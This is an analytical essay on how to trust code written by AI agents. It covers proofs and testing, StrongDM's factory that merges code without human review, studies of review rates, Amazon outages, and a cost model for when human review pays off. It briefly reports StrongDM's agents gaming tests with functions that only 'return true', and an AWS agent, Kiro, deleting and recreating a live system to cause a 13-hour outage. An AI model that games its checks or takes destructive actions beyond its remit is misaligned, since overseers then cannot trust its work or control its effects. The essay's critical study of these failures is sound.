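Keles is optimistic about proof but objects to the phrase "formally verified software". He argues that people can verify particular properties of a program, and that they should list those properties along with everything the proof relies on. An article by Gunton shows why, using the example of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. In October 2025, the company Succinct announced an effort to verify all of the system's core components. Gunton describes what the completed proofs established, some known limits, and further gaps discovered only later.

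Keles also recommends testing alongside proof, partly because people can check test results more easily. Anyone can run the input in a bug report and see the program fail. To trust a proof, they have to understand its definitions and its description of the machine, and a mistake in either could undermine the whole result. Experts used to catch many such mistakes by studying important proofs for years, as they did with CompCert and seL4. Agents now produce too many proofs for experts to study each one that way.

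*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) combines the two methods. Claude Opus 5.5 copied functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean. Before an agent proved anything about a copy, it ran the copy and the original on tens of thousands of inputs and compared the results. A second agent then reviewed the work. The project has covered 16% of CPython so far and produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

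The testing doesn't prove that each copy matches the original, so a theorem about the copy might still be false for CPython. The bug reports don't depend on an exact match, because somebody can confirm each one by running Python. Attempting a proof can therefore be worthwhile even if nobody trusts the finished theorem. Tolmach and Klaus give a similar example, in which the head of Claude Code had Claude formalize part of Anthropic's software and got 16 pull requests fixing bugs.

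Some requirements may never suit a proof. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seats, whose quality depends on comfort and taste. For the shop, a proof can guarantee that `page_count` never produces an empty page, but not that ten products per page is a good number for customers.

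## Merging agent code without human review

Proofs are still rare, so most teams rely on tests, scanners and a person who reads each change before merging it. Some teams now skip the human review. StrongDM, which sells software that controls who can access a company's systems, announced in February 2026 that one of its teams bars people from writing or reviewing code. Whether that is sensible depends on how many faults get past the remaining checks, how much harm they do, and how many of them a reviewer would have caught.

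### StrongDM's software factory

Justin McCarthy, the company's chief technology officer, started the team with two colleagues in July 2025. McCarthy (2026) recalls in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that they made little progress until they added tests, and that the agents then began taking shortcuts. A function that contains only `return true` will pass any test that checks only whether the function returns true.

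The team turned to *scenarios*, which describe how someone uses the product from start to finish. For example, a new employee might ask for access to a spreadsheet, get a manager's approval and open the file. The team often keeps the scenarios outside the codebase, so the agents can't rewrite them or fit the code to them.

StrongDM's product depends on other companies' services, and running thousands of scenarios an hour against the real ones would exceed their usage limits. Agents therefore built working imitations of six services, including Slack and the login service Okta. Willison (2026) explains in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* that the agents worked from each service's public documentation, and that the goal was full compatibility with the popular code libraries programs use to talk to the real service. The team can also use the imitations to test failures that would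 be dangerous to cause in a live service.

A language model can then judge whether each run would have satisfied the user. If the team ran 200 scenarios ten times each and the judge approved 1,960 of the 2,000 runs, the "satisfaction" score would be 98%. McCarthy prefers a fraction to a pass or fail because much of the software itself contains language models. Nobody inspects the code. StrongDM's *Techniques* compares it to the weights of a machine-learning model, which people judge only by what the model does. According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, the agents keep working until the held-out scenarios pass and stay passing.

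### The case for the factory and against it

Willison compares the hidden scenarios to an outside testing team, which is expensive but very effective. This is a strong argument because someone reading a pull request can only guess what happens if Okta stops responding halfway through a login, while the factory can test it hundreds of times. The evidence on held-out tests also supports hiding the scenarios, especially if they combine features.

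But the scenarios also determine when the agents can stop, so they are less independent than they seem. Even an agent that can't read the scenarios gets another try whenever its code fails them. If the scenarios pass one wrong version in 100, about 40% of the tasks the agent can't solve will end in a pass within 50 tries. Requiring the scenarios to keep passing removes lucky passes but doesn't catch faults that no scenario triggers. A second set of scenarios whose results the agents never see would be better evidence.

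The imitations may also differ from the real services. An agent that works from Okta's documentation will copy what Okta is supposed to do, and compatibility with the libraries covers only the requests they make. More runs against the same imitation won't close this model gap.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects to using the same kind of AI as both builder and judge, because both may miss the same errors. It accepts that agents may write better code than people. Its larger concern is that when the code fails, nobody will know why it failed or how to fix it, because engineers will have stopped reading code years earlier.

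For a security product, an average satisfaction score also doesn't show how serious the failures are. A score of 98% would be alarming if the other 2% of runs let unauthorized users in, even though it would be reassuring if those runs only had clumsy wording.

McCarthy's account gives no satisfaction scores, defect counts or incident figures, so outsiders can't compare the factory with ordinary review. Willison saw working demonstrations in October 2025, which are evidence that the method produces running software but don't measure how often that software is wrong. Willison also doubts the economics. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on AI use, or about $20,000 a month. Another security company, Delinea, completed its purchase of StrongDM in March 2026 (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*),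 but a buyer can have many reasons for a purchase, so this is weak evidence of the code's quality.

### Twice the changes, no more reverts

Better data come from a company that reduced human review without abolishing it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software firm that set out in June 2025 to double its merged pull requests per engineer. They had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 a month, up from 21.2, and review had changed a great deal:

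| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

*Reverts*, changes that undo earlier ones, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that human review was unnecessary, because people still reviewed two-thirds of the changes.

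A revert rate also misses any fault that someone fixes with a new change. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold. They can't tell whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or new ones. They found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature, but they call this link coarse.

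Some faults take longer than two weeks to appear. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a November 2026 outage that Microsoft traced to a fix it had released in July. The servers locked up only under a certain kind of load. Microsoft says AI agents had nothing to do with the outage, but a fault in an agent's code could stay hidden in the same way. A security hole may never lead to a revert if only an attacker notices it.

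*What validation looks like in a two-person software factory* (Cate, 2026) describes the system behind Twill, a hiring marketplace with a much smaller team. Monthly merges rose from 31 in April to 931 in November. The team made eight urgent fixes in August, when the platform launched, seven of them for defects. In November it made four, one of them for a defect.

Agents review these changes, and each bug fix must come with a test that fails when the agent deliberately breaks the fix. The team spends more on running its automated checks than on AI. One defect among 931 merges is encouraging, but the count excludes faults that could wait for an ordinary fix, and the account comes from Cate, who helped build the system.

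### How much people check, and how much they catch

Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* covers more than 1,100 enterprise developers. Of these, 96% did not fully trust AI-written code, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it benefits if people think developers check too little. The two answers also conflict less than they seem to, because a developer who checks everything except throwaway scripts doesn't "always" check, and few careful developers would say they fully trust anybody's code.

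People can miss faults even when they check the code. LeadDev's *You can’t verify all the AI-generated code* (2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University class, taught by Christian Kästner, in which students had to fix a security hole. A coding assistant proposed a solution that sounded robust but didn't work at all, and about 80% of the students lost points because they believed it. Professional reviewers should do better, but they may not if they approve twice as many changes without comment.

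### Outages at Amazon

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in a week. During one, customers couldn't check out or see prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back months. Somebody deleted the reference before the meeting Amazon had prepared the document for.

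Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. An engineer had followed bad advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems then let the mistake have "broader impact than it should have". Amazon doesn't say which incident this was, so this evidence isn't enough to blame AI for the six-hour outage. If no AI-written code was involved, human review of such code would not have helped either.

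In an earlier and more relevant case, engineers at Amazon's cloud division let the agent Kiro make changes without oversight, which led to a 13-hour outage, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Kiro had an operator's permissions, and the division reportedly made peer review mandatory only afterwards. Amazon blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. Both accounts can be true, because a second person might have stopped the deletion and tighter permissions would have prevented it.

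Outages alone can't show whether agents are riskier than people. Roda notes in *When nobody checks the work* that no one has linked AI to Microsoft's November outage or to the failure that grounded US flights the next day. In both cases, a routine change got past the existing safeguards.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let *f* be the chance that a change is wrong given that it passed every automated check. This differs from *b*, the chance that a wrong change passes. If an agent solves 76% of its tasks and the checks pass one wrong solution in ten, *f* is about 3%.

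Let *C* be the cost of a fault that reaches users, and *R* the cost of a review. Without review, the average loss per change is *f* × *C*. If a reviewer would catch every fault, review replaces that loss with a fixed cost of *R*, so skipping it is cheaper when

*f* × *C* < *R*

When *f* is 3%, a $500 fault costs an average of $15 per change, which is less than a $60 review. A $50,000 fault costs $1,500 per change, far more than the review. Reviewing and merging without review cost the same on average when a fault costs $2,000.

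Now suppose the reviewer catches only a share *d* of the faults. The review then saves *d* × *f* × *C*, and skipping it is cheaper when that is less than *R*:

| Cost of the fault | Saved if review catches all faults | Saved if it catches half | Saved if it catches a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $15 | $7.50 | $3 |
| $5,000 | $150 | $75 | $30 |
| $50,000 | $1,500 | $750 | $300 |

The case for skipping review is stronger when the reviewer is poor, but the code is no safer. If a fault costs $50,000 and the reviewer catches a fifth of faults, the remaining loss still averages $1,200 per change. Spending the money on better automated checks may then make more sense than either reviewing the change or skipping review.

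A rare, expensive fault can raise *C* far above the cost of a typical one. If 99 faults in 100 cost $500 and the other costs $500,000, the average is $5,495. At a 3% fault rate, the expected loss is about $165 per change, enough to justify a $60 review that catches every fault. A company that couldn't survive the $500,000 loss should not rely on an average. A company may also underestimate *C* if its customers bear the damage, and Stanford Law School points out that software contracts commonly disclaim liability.

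A team can estimate *f* by carefully reviewing a random sample of merged changes. The sample has to be large, because finding three faulty changes in 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%, which puts the break-even cost between roughly $700 and $10,000. The team could estimate *d* by planting known faults in some changes.

The rule also leaves out what reviewers learn about the code. In *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, Osmani (2026) asks how an engineer will debug a failure at two in the morning if even the person who submitted the code can't explain it. The value of *f* also depends on what counts as wrong, as METR's study of maintainers showed.

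### Releasing to a few users first

A team can also reduce *C* with a staged release, giving a new version to a small share of users and watching for errors before extending it to everyone. If something goes wrong, the team *rolls back* to the previous version. A feature flag, a switch that turns one feature on or off for chosen users, lets the team do the same with part of a program.

Suppose a fault would cost $50,000 if it reached all the shop's customers, and $500 if the shop noticed it while only 1% had the new version. If monitoring catches 90% of faults at that stage, the average cost is

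0.9 × $500 + 0.1 × $50,000 = $5,450

At 3%, this is still $164 per change, more than the $60 a review costs. Monitoring would have to catch about 97% of faults to bring the average cost per fault down to the $2,000 break-even point.

That is a high bar, because monitoring mostly detects crashes, errors and slow replies, and the empty third page causes none of these. A fault that affects one request in 10,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 30,000 requests. The Microsoft fault lasted more than three months, so a release staged over a week could easily have missed it.

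Rolling back also restores only the program:

| Harm | What rolling back does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout crashes | Ends it | Lost sales |
| Customers pay the wrong price | Stops further mistakes | Refunds |
| The program deletes orders | Stops further deletions | Restoring a backup, which may lack the latest orders |
| Customer data leak | Stops further leaks | Copies that nobody can recall |

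Twill's two-person team focuses its human checks on changes of this kind. An owner must approve every database change. Before a release, the team tries these changes on a restored copy of the live data, and a person reviews how many rows each will affect. Osmani would require a human security review for any code that handles logins, payments, secrets or untrusted input.

A staged release offers little protection against leaks because the damage doesn't depend on how many users have the new version. If the faulty `download` function reached only 1% of the shop's visitors, one attacker among them could still copy every invoice before anybody rolled it back.
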